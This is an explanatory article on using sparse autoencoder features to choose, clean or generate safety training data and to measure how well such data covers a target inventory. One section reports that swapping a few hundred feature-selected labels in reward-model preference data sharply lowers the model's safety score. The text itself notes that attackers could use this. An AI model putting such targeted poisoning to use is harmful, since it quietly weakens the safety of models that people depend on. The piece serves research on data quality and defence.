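When a pool is too large to train on, features can help choose which examples to keep. In *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025) go through a dataset from the longest instruction to the shortest and keep an example if it activates a feature that no kept example has activated. If a full pass doesn't yield enough examples, they clear the record of activated features and go through the remaining examples again.

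An invented pool of four prompts shows how the rule works:

| Prompt, longest first | Features it fires | New features | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Robbery, knives, night-time | 3 | Yes |
| B | Robbery, knives | 0 | No |
| C | Selling drugs, night-time | 1 | Yes |
| D | Calendar dates | 1 | Yes |

The rule accepts prompt D because of a feature unrelated to safety. A developer choosing safety data would probably want to count only the features in the target inventory, and the rule would then reject D.

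The researchers tested the method on general instruction data by fine-tuning Llama 2 13B and measuring how well it followed checkable instructions, such as using a keyword three times. When trained on 3,000 examples selected from a set of 70,000, the model followed 50.96% of the instructions under the more lenient scoring. It followed 52.04% when trained on the whole set and 46.16% with the best rival selection method.

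On a second dataset, the lead disappeared as the number of chosen examples grew. With 1,000 examples, choosing by features scored 44.89%, against 35.37% for the best competing method, which takes the longest instructions. With 3,000 examples, the two methods were almost level, at 43.65% and 43.29%. With 5,000, taking the longest instructions scored higher, at 41.97% against 38.97%. The effects of length and features are hard to separate, because longer texts activate more features (the correlation is 0.92) and the feature method also starts with the longest instructions. The main comparison also has no randomly chosen subset, so it doesn't show how much any of these methods improves on random selection.

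Yang and colleagues use a second rule for larger subsets, which keeps an example unless it activates at least 80% of the features covered so far. Taken literally, this rule soon stops rejecting anything, because the covered set keeps growing and no single text can activate most of it. It still scored 43.65% in the test with 5,000 examples, better than selecting the longest instructions.

The choice of SAE could also change which examples are selected. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier work in which SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learned substantially different features. Yang and colleagues got broadly similar scores with a second SAE, but two SAEs can lead to similar scores while selecting different examples. For a rare harm, the choice of SAE could affect whether the subset includes any examples of it.

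Yang and colleagues leave safety to future work. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) scores common and rare features separately when selecting images. That distinction would suit safety data, where the purpose of searching is to find rare requests.

### Cleaning and corrupting preference data

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, use features to change the data behind a reward model, which scores a chat model's answers during training. This data consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The researchers trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 such pairs from two safety datasets, and then trained an SAE on the reward model's activations. They scored each feature $i$ by how much more active it is in the chosen responses:

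$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

Here $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the feature's total activations over all chosen and all rejected responses, and $C$ is the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ over all features. If $C$ is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.4, while a rare one with totals of 3 and 1 scores about 0.02. So this measure, like the frequency test, tends to miss rare kinds of harm.

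GPT-4o rated the features with the largest positive or negative scores from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 that got a 5. They used these features to score every pair. A high score means the chosen response looks safer than the rejected one, based on these features. To corrupt the data, they swapped the chosen and rejected labels on the highest-scoring pairs. To clean it, they removed the lowest-scoring pairs. They then trained new reward models and tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses.

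| Change to the data | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.30 | 89.39 | 94.86 | 89.11 |
| 0.5% of labels swapped, chosen by features | 83.11 | 89.11 | 86.89 | 90.78 |
| 5% swapped, chosen by features | 71.76 | 91.34 | 75.14 | 90.50 |
| 5% swapped at random | 92.84 | 84.08 | 93.92 | 84.64 |
| 4% of pairs removed, chosen by features | 94.20 | 90.77 | 96.46 | 90.86 |
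| 4% removed at random | 92.97 | 91.06 | 94.32 | 92.74 |

Swapping about 500 labels, on pairs chosen by their features, lowered the smaller model's safety score by 9 points but barely lowered its chat score. Ten times as many random swaps did not lower its safety score. The features identify pairs that matter for safety, so an attacker could use them as well as a developer.

The evidence for cleaning is much weaker. The researchers tried removing between 2% and 10% of the pairs, and the best result, at 4%, was a gain of 1.9 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger. When they removed the same amounts at random, the smaller model's safety score ranged from 91.22 to 92.97, so a gain of this size isn't far outside ordinary variation. Ranking the pairs by GPT-4o mini's scores did worse, with a safety score of 92.57 after removing 4%, which gives some support for using features. The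 starting scores were high, which left little room to improve, and the gains might be larger on data with more mistakes.

Removing low-scoring pairs could also make a model refuse too much. In one negatively scored pair from the paper, a user asks how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story. The chosen response gives writing advice and the rejected one refuses, so the label is right, but the refusal scores as safer on the features. In another such pair, the user asks how to exploit someone's personal information without getting caught. The chosen response starts to explain how and the rejected one advises against it, so the label looks wrong.

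Cleaning by score flags both pairs as suspect, although the first would teach the reward model to give lower scores to needless refusals. Having a person read the low-scoring pairs and correct any wrong labels would be safer. Shi and colleagues didn't test that, and they report a single safety score that doesn't separate the two kinds of mistake. They also tested only the reward model, not a chat model trained on its scores.

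### Removing knowledge during pretraining

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, use SAEs much earlier, to help remove a subject from pretraining data. They chose medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. They used SAEs to help label individual tokens as medical, then trained small, low-compute classifiers on these labels to filter the whole corpus. The stronger version of their filter replaces each medical token with a placeholder and leaves it out of the training loss.

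The largest model trained this way, with 1.8 billion parameters, was so poor at medical text that an unfiltered model could match it with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was less effective, as an unfiltered model could match the result with about 1/30 of the computing power. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

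Filtering pretraining data tries to stop the model from learning about a harmful subject, whereas filling gaps in safety data relies on the model already having the harmful concept. A model that knows little about a subject might be harder to teach to refuse questions about it, and earlier studies of toxic text had found a problem of this kind. But for medicine, Rathi and Radford found that refusal training generalised better in the models with token filtering than in the unfiltered one. A developer could therefore use both approaches, although filtering has to happen before pretraining and so can't help with a model that already exists.

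### When the pool runs out

Searching takes more computing as requests get rarer. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 asks about forged cargo papers and a developer wants 20 examples. The developer would have to run about 2 million conversations through the model and its SAE. If the feature also fires on 0.1% of unrelated conversations, the 20 real examples will be mixed in with about 2,000 false matches. Having a language model write 20 prompts would take far less computing.

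Examples found in existing data show that people make such requests and how they phrase them. But if the model complied with a harmful request in a chat log, the developer can keep only the prompt, and somebody still has to write the refusal.

Searching a larger pool of examples may not help if the same process produced all of them. For example, WildJailbreak's disguised prompts are rewrites of its direct prompts. If GPT-4 never wrote a direct prompt requesting forged cargo papers, searching the disguised prompts is unlikely to find one.

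## Writing new examples for a missing feature

When no existing text contains the requests that a safety dataset lacks, a developer can have a language model write them. The Qwen Team and Li and colleagues both start from the description of a missing feature, then run the new text through the SAE to check that the feature fires. The Qwen Team's procedure produces prompts with refusals or helpful answers. Li and colleagues put more effort into making the feature fire.

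### Prompts, responses and verification

In *Qwen-Scope*, a language model reads the description of the target feature and writes a direct prompt, which asks plainly for whatever the description covers. It then rewrites the direct prompt into one or more disguised variants that keep the intent but look more like real jailbreaks. For forged cargo papers, the direct prompt might ask for a false customs declaration, and a variant might ask for the same document inside an unrelated cover story. In symbols, the procedure is:

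$$x^{\text{van}} \sim G_{\text{van}}(e_f), \qquad x_k^{\text{adv}} \sim G_{\text{adv}}(x^{\text{van}}, \eta_k), \qquad y \sim G_{\text{resp}}(x, z)$$

Each $G$ is a call to a language model, with its inputs in brackets. Here $e_f$ is the description of feature $f$, $x^{\text{van}}$ is the direct prompt, and $\eta_k$ is the style of disguise for variant $k$. The response $y$ depends on the prompt $x$ and a label $z$, which marks the prompt as harmful or harmless. Harmful prompts get a refusal, with a safe alternative where one makes sense, and harmless prompts get an ordinary helpful answer.

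The team checks each prompt by running it through Qwen3-8B and its SAE, and keeps it only if the target feature activates. This can't catch a wrong label. For example, a history question about drugs that was mislabelled as harmful would get a refusal and still pass.

A disguised variant can lose the original intent and still activate the feature by accident, so the Qwen Team suggests first filtering out rewrites that have changed the meaning or the risk category.

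### Strong and weak examples as a guide

Li and colleagues argue that a description alone gives little control over whether the feature fires, or how strongly. Their method, FAC Synthesis, works in two steps for each missing feature. First, the generator writes several candidates from the description, and the SAE measures the feature's activation on each one. The researchers pick the candidates with the highest and lowest activation. Second, the generator writes new candidates from the description and this pair. The researchers discard any that don't exceed the activation threshold and keep those with the highest activation among the rest.

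They justify the pair with a result from learning theory. It limits the expected gap between a model's average loss on $n$ synthetic examples, $\hat{R}$, and its expected loss on everything the generator might have written, $R$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,|R - \hat{R}| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n} H(S)} + \frac{c}{n} H(S)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ and $c$ describe how much the loss varies, and $H(S)$ is the entropy of the dataset, which measures how unpredictable its contents are. Showing the generator a pair narrows what it writes, which lowers the entropy and therefore the limit on the gap. But a generator that always wrote the same sentence would have zero entropy, and its data would be useless. The formula is a reason to keep each feature's examples on target, but the variety has to come from covering many features.

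### The cheating feature from start to finish

Feature 17612 is the toxicity feature about cheating in tests. The passages that activate it most strongly include a request for help with cheating and a mention of using a phone in the middle of a test. GPT-4o mini summarised them as a desire to cheat in exams, a form of academic dishonesty. It classified the feature as relevant to toxicity, even though its list of toxic intents doesn't mention cheating in exams.

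The candidates and activations below are invented, but they show how the method gets from that summary to a new query:

| Step | Candidate | Activation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How can I cheat on my history test without getting caught? | 3.1 | Strong example |
| 1 | Can I keep my phone out during the exam? | 1.2 | Not used |
| 1 | Where can I buy a finished term paper? | 0 | Weak example |
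| 2 | What's the best way to hide notes in a final exam? | 3.4 | Kept |
| 2 | How do people get answers during a test? | 2.0 | Passes the threshold but ranks lower |
| 2 | Can I hand in my brother's old essay? | 0 | Discarded |

Buying a term paper is also academic dishonesty, so it fits the summary. The pair suggests that the feature responds to tests but not essays, which the summary leaves unclear. However, only one of the two examples mentions getting caught. The pair doesn't show which difference matters, so the generator might add "without getting caught" to every query.

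The pair doesn't help if none of the first candidates activates the feature. Li and colleagues require the strong example's activation to be at least the threshold, but their default threshold is 0 and activations are never negative, so every candidate qualifies.

In the query they publish for this feature, a user asks how people cheat on tests without getting into trouble, then asks for help writing a story about it. They count the query as toxic because it asks for ways to cheat. The label is enough to train their classifier, but someone building refusal data would also have to write an answer. It isn't obvious that the answer should be a refusal, because a model could help with the story without giving useful advice on cheating.

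### One step or two

Li and colleagues tested whether the pair helps by comparing the two-step method with generating examples directly from the description. The table shows the percentage of missing features that fired on at least one generated example.

| Threshold | Toxicity, one step | Toxicity, two steps | Reward modelling, one step | Reward modelling, two steps | Instruction following, one step | Instruction following, two steps |
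|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.6 | 81.8 | 76.6 | 87.8 | 85.2 | 91.4 |
| 1 | 41.1 | 45.8 | 48.4 | 52.2 | 56.7 | 61.6 |
| 2 | 31.8 | 40.7 | 38.1 | 42.0 | 47.4 | 52.9 |

Two steps did better in every pair of columns. For toxicity at a threshold of 0, the percentages correspond to 149 and 175 of the 214 missing features. But the behaviour-steering percentages are based on only five and seven features, so a single feature changes them by 14 to 20 percentage points.

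Some of the gain may come from extra attempts, because the two-step method has the generator write for each feature twice. If a feature fires on 20% of attempts, the chance of at least one success is 67% with five attempts and 89% with ten. A fair test would give both methods the same number of attempts. The comparison also measures only whether features fire, not how much better a classifier trained on the two-step data would be.

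In a second round, Li and colleagues found 113 features that were still missing after training on the first synthetic dataset and generated examples for them. The new data activated 63.7% of these features, and the classifier's score rose from 61.08 to 64.18. The success rate was lower than in the first round, which may mean that the remaining features were harder to activate.

### When a fitting text doesn't fire the feature

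Even with two steps, 39 of the 214 toxicity features didn't fire on any of the generated examples. Some descriptions may have been wrong or too broad. But a feature can also fail to fire on text that closely resembles the examples it does fire on. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) studied how often this happens.

One study defines a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on texts similar to those that already activate it. For each feature, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 short passages that activate it and asked for more of the same kind, without describing the feature. If the feature fired on seven of ten new passages, its sensitivity was 0.7.

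Their main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Most of the 2,061 features they analysed scored well. But of the 1,347 easiest to interpret, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth. Eight never fired. Three of these probably failed because the new passages began with the relevant words, and a feature can respond only to a token and what comes before it.

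Tian and colleagues also checked whether the new texts matched the feature's activating passages. Annotators, including one of the researchers, compared each text with those passages without knowing where the text came from. Of the 62 generated texts that did not activate the feature, they rated 79% as indistinguishable from the activating passages. Real activating passages got that rating 83% of the time, so poor writing explains few of the failures.

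Feature absorption is one known reason a feature may not fire on a relevant example. If a dictionary has one feature for maths and a narrower one for algebra, the SAE may learn to leave the maths feature off when the algebra feature is on, because training rewards it for using few features at a time. Similarly, a feature for cheating might not fire on a question about hiding a phone in an exam if the dictionary has a narrower feature for hidden phones. A top-k SAE can also drop a relevant feature because k other features are stronger at that token.

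Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity. The average was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. This is a drawback when searching for rare requests, because a larger dictionary is more likely to have a specific feature for one. At the same dictionary size, SAEs that allowed more active features per token had higher sensitivity. This is a disadvantage for the SAE that Li and colleagues used, which allows fewer active features per token than the one in *Qwen-Scope*.

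These averages probably overstate the sensitivity a developer would see when writing safety data. Tian and colleagues left out features that fired fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens, which would exclude most features for rare harms. They also left out features that often failed to fire when their own passages were shortened to about ten tokens of context on either side. In a separate collection of 112 SAEs, average sensitivity was 0.83 before this second filter and 0.98 after it. The filter makes sense for their purpose, since a feature that needs a long context isn't necessarily faulty. But direct prompts are often short, so a developer would see these features fail to fire.

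When a feature has low sensitivity, the generator needs more attempts to produce an example that passes verification. If the feature fires on a fifth of matching texts, this takes five attempts on average, and if the feature has zero sensitivity, no example will ever pass. Low sensitivity can also make a feature look missing when the dataset already covers the request. If the seed data contains three requests of the right kind and the feature fires on each with a probability of 0.2, there is a 51% chance that it fires on none of them.

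A discarded example may still be worth training on. For instance, a request for forged cargo papers, paired with a good refusal, could teach the model something even if the feature doesn't fire. Training one model on verified examples and another on an equal number of unverified ones could show what verification adds, but neither of the two data-writing studies makes that comparison.

### Descriptions and trigger phrases

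In early experiments, Tian and colleagues found that adding a feature's description to the prompt made the generated text less likely to activate the feature. They attributed this to descriptions that were too general or imprecise. Both data-writing methods start from such descriptions, although the strong and weak pair in FAC Synthesis partly compensates for this problem. A developer who has anchor data could also show the generator a real passage from that data that activates the feature.

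A generator that is shown real passages may copy the words that trigger the feature without expressing the idea behind them. Some of the examples that Li and colleagues published for behaviour steering seem to have this problem. The passages that most strongly activate their sycophancy feature are all versions of "Sure, I'd" or "Of course! I'd". In the generated example, a professor gives her opinion of AI art and asks the model to agree, then awkwardly suggests that it act as if it were saying "Sure, I'd be happy to agree". Another feature fires most strongly on insults such as "How incompetent are you?", and the example written for it repeats that insult word for word.

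Text like this can easily pass verification because the phrase alone may be enough to activate the feature. Ranking by activation could make the problem worse, since the highest-ranked examples are likely to be the ones most similar to the passages that activate the feature most strongly. The new data would then add little of the variety it was written to provide.

Checking for shared wording would catch obvious copying. Tian and colleagues found that two texts for the same feature shared a run of at least five tokens in 3.1% of pairs with one generated and one real text, and in 3.7% of pairs of real texts. So a generator can imitate a feature's passages without copying long stretches of them. A check for five-token runs would still miss a trigger as short as "Sure, I'd".

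### Choosing a generator and other settings

Li and colleagues tested two generators at five temperatures. A higher temperature makes the generator's choice of words more random, so the text is more varied. The table gives the classifier's scores on the toxicity task.

| Temperature | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 46.71 | 44.86 |
| 0.6 | 47.80 | 44.88 |
| 0.8 | 49.12 | 44.90 |
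| 1.0 | 47.71 | 45.04 |
| 1.2 | 46.40 | 44.55 |

The classifier scored 38.97 without any synthetic data, so both generators helped. These scores are lower than the 62.60 in the main results because the researchers trained only the classifier's final layer here. Llama did best at a temperature of 0.8. The researchers suggest that a generator explores the missing features too little at lower temperatures and produces off-topic text at higher ones. Temperature made almost no difference with GPT-4o mini.

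They attribute Llama's lead to the generator and the classifier being based on the same model. But in another experiment, with three models in each role, Llama was also the most reliable generator for classifiers based on Mistral and Qwen2. It may be better at turning these descriptions into text. GPT-4o mini might also have softened some of the harmful requests.

The Qwen Team found that the generator mattered much less. They replaced the GPT models in WildJailbreak's recipe with Gemini-3-Flash for both prompts and responses, and they report very similar results but give no figures. So the generator's effect probably depends on the task and on which models a developer compares.

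FAC Synthesis uses the same activation threshold to decide which features are missing and which new examples pass verification, though a developer could use a separate threshold for each. A higher threshold for new examples leaves more features with no examples that pass. At a threshold of 2, the two-step method covered only about 87 of the 214 toxicity features.

Li and colleagues also varied the number of examples per feature from one to five. The classifier's score kept rising, but they report falling returns, which they measure as the score divided by the base-10 logarithm of the total number of examples. This ratio would fall in almost any case. With 214 features, going from one example each to five raises the logarithm from 2.33 to 3.03, so a score of 49 would have to reach about 64 to keep the ratio constant. The rising score suggests extra examples are still useful, though perhaps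 less so than reaching new features.

For refusal data, several examples per feature can also include both harmful and harmless requests. Four examples could include one direct and one disguised prompt of each kind.

### Bad answers made by steering

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate every response in the data, so a bad response teaches bad behaviour. Reinforcement learning can use bad responses too. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. But the model can learn to avoid a fault only if it appears in those responses, and rare faults seldom appear.

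The Qwen Team had this problem with endless repetition. To find the features behind it, they compared each feature's activation at the first and last appearance of a repeated token in a loop, and picked the features whose activation rose most. For each prompt, the model then wrote all but one of its answers normally. For the remaining answer, the team deliberately steered the model into a loop by strengthening the repetition features at every step. The reward model scored this answer along with the others.

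The training algorithm, DAPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for the same prompt. If four ordinary answers all get a reward of 1, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from them. If one of the four is a steered answer with a reward of 0, the average drops to 0.75. Training then pushes the model away from the looping answer and slightly towards the other three.

The team tested this on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 30 billion parameters and measured how often each one got stuck repeating itself on about 10,000 prompts not used in training. Training with steered answers reduced repetition sharply early on and brought it to a very low level in all three models, while ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it only slightly. The models ran without steering in this test, so they had learned to avoid their own loops, not just the odd text that steering produces.

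The effects on other abilities were mixed. The table shows changes in points from before reinforcement learning, on a multilingual maths test and on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions:

| Model | Maths, ordinary training | Maths, with steered answers | IFEval, ordinary training | IFEval, with steered answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | −0.32 | +5.56 | −2.19 | −1.88 |
| 8B | +0.84 | +2.28 | −0.62 | −2.08 |
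| 30B | +1.08 | +5.84 | +0.31 | −0.73 |

The same features also fire when a model repeats something because the user asked it to, and IFEval includes some instructions like this. The two larger models did worse on IFEval with steered answers than with ordinary training, which could mean they got worse at repeating things on request. But the differences are small, and the overall score doesn't show which instructions the models failed.

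The Qwen Team had first tried steering the model towards better answers, but gave up because steering alone couldn't produce correct answers to problems that need several precise steps. Steering can also make text less fluent, and a model trained on that text might pick up the unnatural style. Neither problem matters much when steering is used to produce bad answers, because it's easier to make a model fail than succeed, and training discourages the awkward text along with the fault.

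The team didn't test steered answers on refusals. Steering one answer could produce a rare kind of response, but covering a missing safety feature usually requires a rare kind of request, so somebody would still have to write the prompt. A developer could then steer one answer towards complying and train the model against it, but would have to generate harmful answers as well as harmful prompts.

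## Measuring the coverage of the synthetic set

Once the SAE has filtered the generated examples, a developer can measure how much of the target inventory the new data covers. Both main studies report this as a percentage, but they divide by different sets of features, so their figures aren't comparable.

### Two ratios

In *Qwen-Scope*, the coverage of a dataset $D$ is the share of the target inventory $\mathcal{T}$ that fires on at least one example:

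$$\mathrm{Cov}(D) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{f \in \mathcal{T}} \mathbf{1}\left[h_{i,f} = 1 \text{ for some } i \in D\right]$$

Li and colleagues call their ratio feature activation coverage (FAC). They divide by the number of relevant features that fire on the anchor data:

$$\mathrm{FAC} = \frac{|F_{\text{gen}}|}{|F_{\text{anchor}}|}$$

Here $F_{\text{gen}}$ is the set of relevant features that fire on the generated data. The table shows both ratios for an invented inventory of five features and a synthetic set of four examples, each of which activates one feature.

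| Feature | Fires on seed data? | Fires on anchor data? | Harmful synthetic examples | Harmless synthetic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Cheating in exams | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Selling drugs | No | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Poison | No | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Forged cargo papers | No | No | 0 | 0 |

The synthetic set covers two of the five features in the inventory, drugs and poison, so Cov(D) is 40%. Those two are among the four features that fire on the anchor data, so FAC is 50%. But they are also the only features missing by the anchor definition, so the developer could truthfully report that the new data fills 100% of the gaps.

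Li and colleagues report 81.78% coverage for toxicity, which seems to be the share of features missing from the seed data that the synthetic set covers, because it matches 175 of 214. This is a reasonable way to judge whether the generator worked, but it excludes every feature the seed data already covered.

### Why random data fills rare gaps slowly

If a feature fires on a share $p$ of prompts, the chance that it fires on none of $n$ randomly chosen prompts is $(1-p)^n$. For a feature that fires on 1 prompt in 10,000, the chance that a random set of 4,000 prompts misses it is $0.9999^{4000}$, or about 67%. The developer would need about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one on which the feature fires.

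The table gives the chance that a random sample covers a feature. The last row gives the expected coverage of an inventory with equal numbers of features at each of the three rates.

| How often the feature fires | 4,000 prompts | 8,000 prompts | 40,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 33% | 55% | 98% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4% | 8% | 33% |
| Whole inventory | 45% | 54% | 77% |

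Doubling the sample from 4,000 to 8,000 prompts raises coverage by only nine points, because most of the extra prompts activate features that the sample already covered. Writing examples for each feature avoids this. At ten examples for each of 400 features, the developer needs 4,000 examples, however rare the requests are in real data.

The Qwen Team also use this kind of growth curve to find test sets with redundant questions. For 17 public test sets, they measured how quickly coverage levelled off as they added questions at random, adjusting for the number of features activated per question. They compared this with how closely small samples of questions reproduced the full test's ranking of 26 model checkpoints. The two measures had a rank correlation of about 0.85. Feature coverage therefore seems to reflect real overlap in what texts are about, at least for tests of knowledge, maths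 and code.

### The 99.74% result

*Qwen-Scope* compares three ways of building a safety set: sampling from WildJailbreak, having a model write safety-related examples without specific targets, and having it write examples for chosen features. The feature-driven set covered 99.74% of the target features with the same budget as the untargeted synthesis. The text gives no numbers for the other two methods, but it reports that sampling from WildJailbreak improved coverage gradually, especially once the remaining features were rare, and that untargeted synthesis left a substantial share of the features uncovered.

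The text doesn't give the size of the inventory or the budget. A coverage of 99.74% could mean one missed feature out of about 385, or two out of about 770.

The comparison may have been unfair to natural sampling. The Qwen Team used a sample of WildJailbreak to find missing features, then measured how well further sampling from WildJailbreak covered them. If they scored only the features missing from the first sample, those features were bound to be rare in the rest of the dataset. Cov(D) is defined over the whole inventory, which would reduce this problem, but the team also describes the missing features as the main targets for synthesis.

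### What the filter guarantees

The team calculate coverage on the examples that passed verification, and an example passes only if it activates its target feature. Coverage is therefore 100% by definition if at least one example passes for every target. The 99.74% is closer to a success rate for the generator, which wrote at least one passing prompt for nearly every feature.

This result is still useful because it means that the descriptions were usually good enough to work from and that very few features were impossible to cover. Li and colleagues' two-step method left 18% of its toxicity targets uncovered, though their SAE keeps fewer features per token, which makes it harder for a target to fire.

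A generator also doesn't need to be very good to reach a high success rate. If one prompt in five activates its target feature, 27 attempts per feature give an expected coverage of 99.8%. The comparison with untargeted synthesis therefore depends on whether the budget counts every attempt or only the examples that passed. If it counts only those that passed, the feature-driven method may have made many more attempts. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same number of attempts and then choose the subset of the untargeted examples that covers the most features.

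Accidental firing probably doesn't explain the result. If a feature fires by chance on 0.1% of unrelated prompts, a set of 4,000 unrelated prompts has a 98% chance of covering it. But the untargeted examples were just as likely to fire features by chance, and they still left many uncovered.

A bigger uncertainty is how strongly the features fire. In Li and colleagues' work, toxicity coverage fell by almost half when they raised the activation threshold from 0 to 1. The Qwen Team reports no figure for a threshold above 0, so many of the features it counts as covered could be only weakly active.

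### A warning from software testing

Software engineers have used a very similar measure since 2017, with mixed results. They have long measured how much of a program's code a set of tests runs, and *DeepXplore* (2017) adapted this idea to neural networks. Its measure, neuron coverage, is the share of neurons $N$ whose output exceeds a threshold $t$ on at least one test input in a set $T$:

$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

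DeepXplore searched for inputs that activated neurons earlier inputs had not, and that made similar networks give different outputs. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks, including cases where a self-driving car would have hit a guard rail. Retraining on these inputs improved accuracy by up to 3%.

The system optimised for both coverage and disagreement, so its success didn't show that coverage was responsible. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested coverage more directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They started with standard attacks that change an image slightly so that a network misreads it, and added a term to the attacks' objective that spreads activity over more neurons. They generated 2,095 test sets, with over 200,000 images in total, for eight networks that recognise digits, recognise objects or steer cars.

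For each of three qualities, they looked at 64 correlations with neuron coverage:

| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Finds errors | 2 | 33 |
| Contains natural-looking inputs | 1 | 44 |
| Produces a balanced range of predictions | 3 | 21 |

Raising neuron coverage usually made the inputs less natural and often made the tests worse at finding errors. It also pushed inputs towards certain predictions, because some categories activate more neurons than others. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making coverage the goal when generating tests, because a generator can raise it at the expense of other qualities, though they don't call the measure useless.

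Retraining a network on examples chosen for coverage is a closer parallel to safety data. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), they found that higher coverage didn't bring a matching rise in the quality of the retrained models. A standard attack that ignored coverage was more effective than the coverage-driven tool they tested.

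Feature coverage avoids some of these problems. A target inventory leaves out irrelevant features, whereas neuron coverage counts every neuron. A language model writing from a description is also more likely to produce a natural input than a program altering pixels. However, ranking prompts by activation, as Li and colleagues do, can favor unnatural text, much as neuron coverage can favor unnatural images. Their sycophancy example, which awkwardly repeats the phrase that activates its feature, seems to show this effect.

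### One example or a thousand

Coverage also doesn't measure how many examples activate each feature. Suppose two datasets each have 1,000 examples for the same ten features. One has 100 examples per feature, while the other has 991 for robbery and one for each of the other nine. Both have 100% coverage, but a model trained on the second would probably learn little about the features other than robbery.

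The Qwen Team describe coverage in *Qwen-Scope* as a "first pass support estimate" and not a complete measure of whether the training data is adequate.

Li and colleagues tried two alternatives on the toxicity task. One weights each feature by the share of generated examples that activate it, and the other by its average activation.

| Measure | Coverage | Classifier score |
|---|---|---|
| Fires or doesn't | 81.78% | 62.60 |
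| Weighted by frequency | 79.44% | 61.74 |
| Weighted by activation | 83.65% | 63.01 |

The paper concludes that which features the data covers matters more than how often or how strongly they fire. The evidence for this is weak. The classifier scores differ by less than 1.3 points, while the standard deviation for the main method is 4.41, so the test can't distinguish the three measures. The final toxicity set also had only 200 examples for 214 missing features, or about one per feature, which left little data for measuring frequency.

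Simple yes-or-no coverage has the practical advantage that adding tests never lowers it. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) explains that this isn't true of a newer measure for neural networks, which has no threshold and instead uses the variance of each neuron's output and how the outputs vary together. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

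That measure handles this by ignoring any test that lowers the score. But then the result depends on the order of the tests, and Kim and colleagues found that changing the order could lower the score by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

Weighting features by frequency has a similar drawback. A feature that fires on two of ten examples has a frequency of 20%. If the developer adds ten good examples on other subjects, the feature's frequency drops to 10%, even though the set still contains the same two examples.

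A capped count would avoid both problems. The developer could give each feature one third of a point per example, up to three examples, and average the scores over the inventory. In the invented dataset, drugs would score 1, poison one third and the others 0, for an average of 27% instead of 40%. Adding examples can never lower this score, their order doesn't matter, and the maximum is 100%.

### Checks beyond a single percentage

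Each of these checks would reveal faults that a high coverage figure can hide:

| Check | What it would catch |
|---|---|
| Number of examples per feature | Features that depend on a single example |
| Coverage by label | Features with only refusals or only helpful answers |
| Another dictionary or layer | Examples that fit the quirks of one dictionary |
| Human reading | Wrong labels, copied trigger phrases and disguised prompts that lost their meaning |
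| Estimate of unseen categories | Kinds of request that the collected data hasn't reached yet |
| Held-out requests | Real requests that the synthetic set doesn't resemble |

Counting coverage by label works for synthetic data as it does for seed data. In the invented dataset, harmful examples cover 20% of the inventory and harmless examples cover 40%. Only drugs, which makes up 20% of the inventory, has both harmful and harmless examples.

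A developer could take a second dictionary from another layer of the same model or from a separately trained SAE. According to Alibaba Cloud, the Qwen-Scope dictionaries were trained on 500 million tokens of pretraining data. *Safety Dictionary Top-K*, a set of SAEs released with a paper on models' vulnerabilities, was trained on the same number of tokens, but half its text came from BeaverTails, a collection of safety-related prompts, so it might divide harmful requests more finely. If a synthetic set covered 99% of the relevant features in the first dictionary but only 70% in the second, the developer would know that much of the apparent coverage depended on the choice of dictionary.

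Li and colleagues tried dictionaries with about 16,000, 65,000 and 131,000 features, and the classifier scored 59.74, 62.60 and 62.67. This suggests the method doesn't depend heavily on dictionary size. But these scores don't measure whether data built with one dictionary also covers the features of another.

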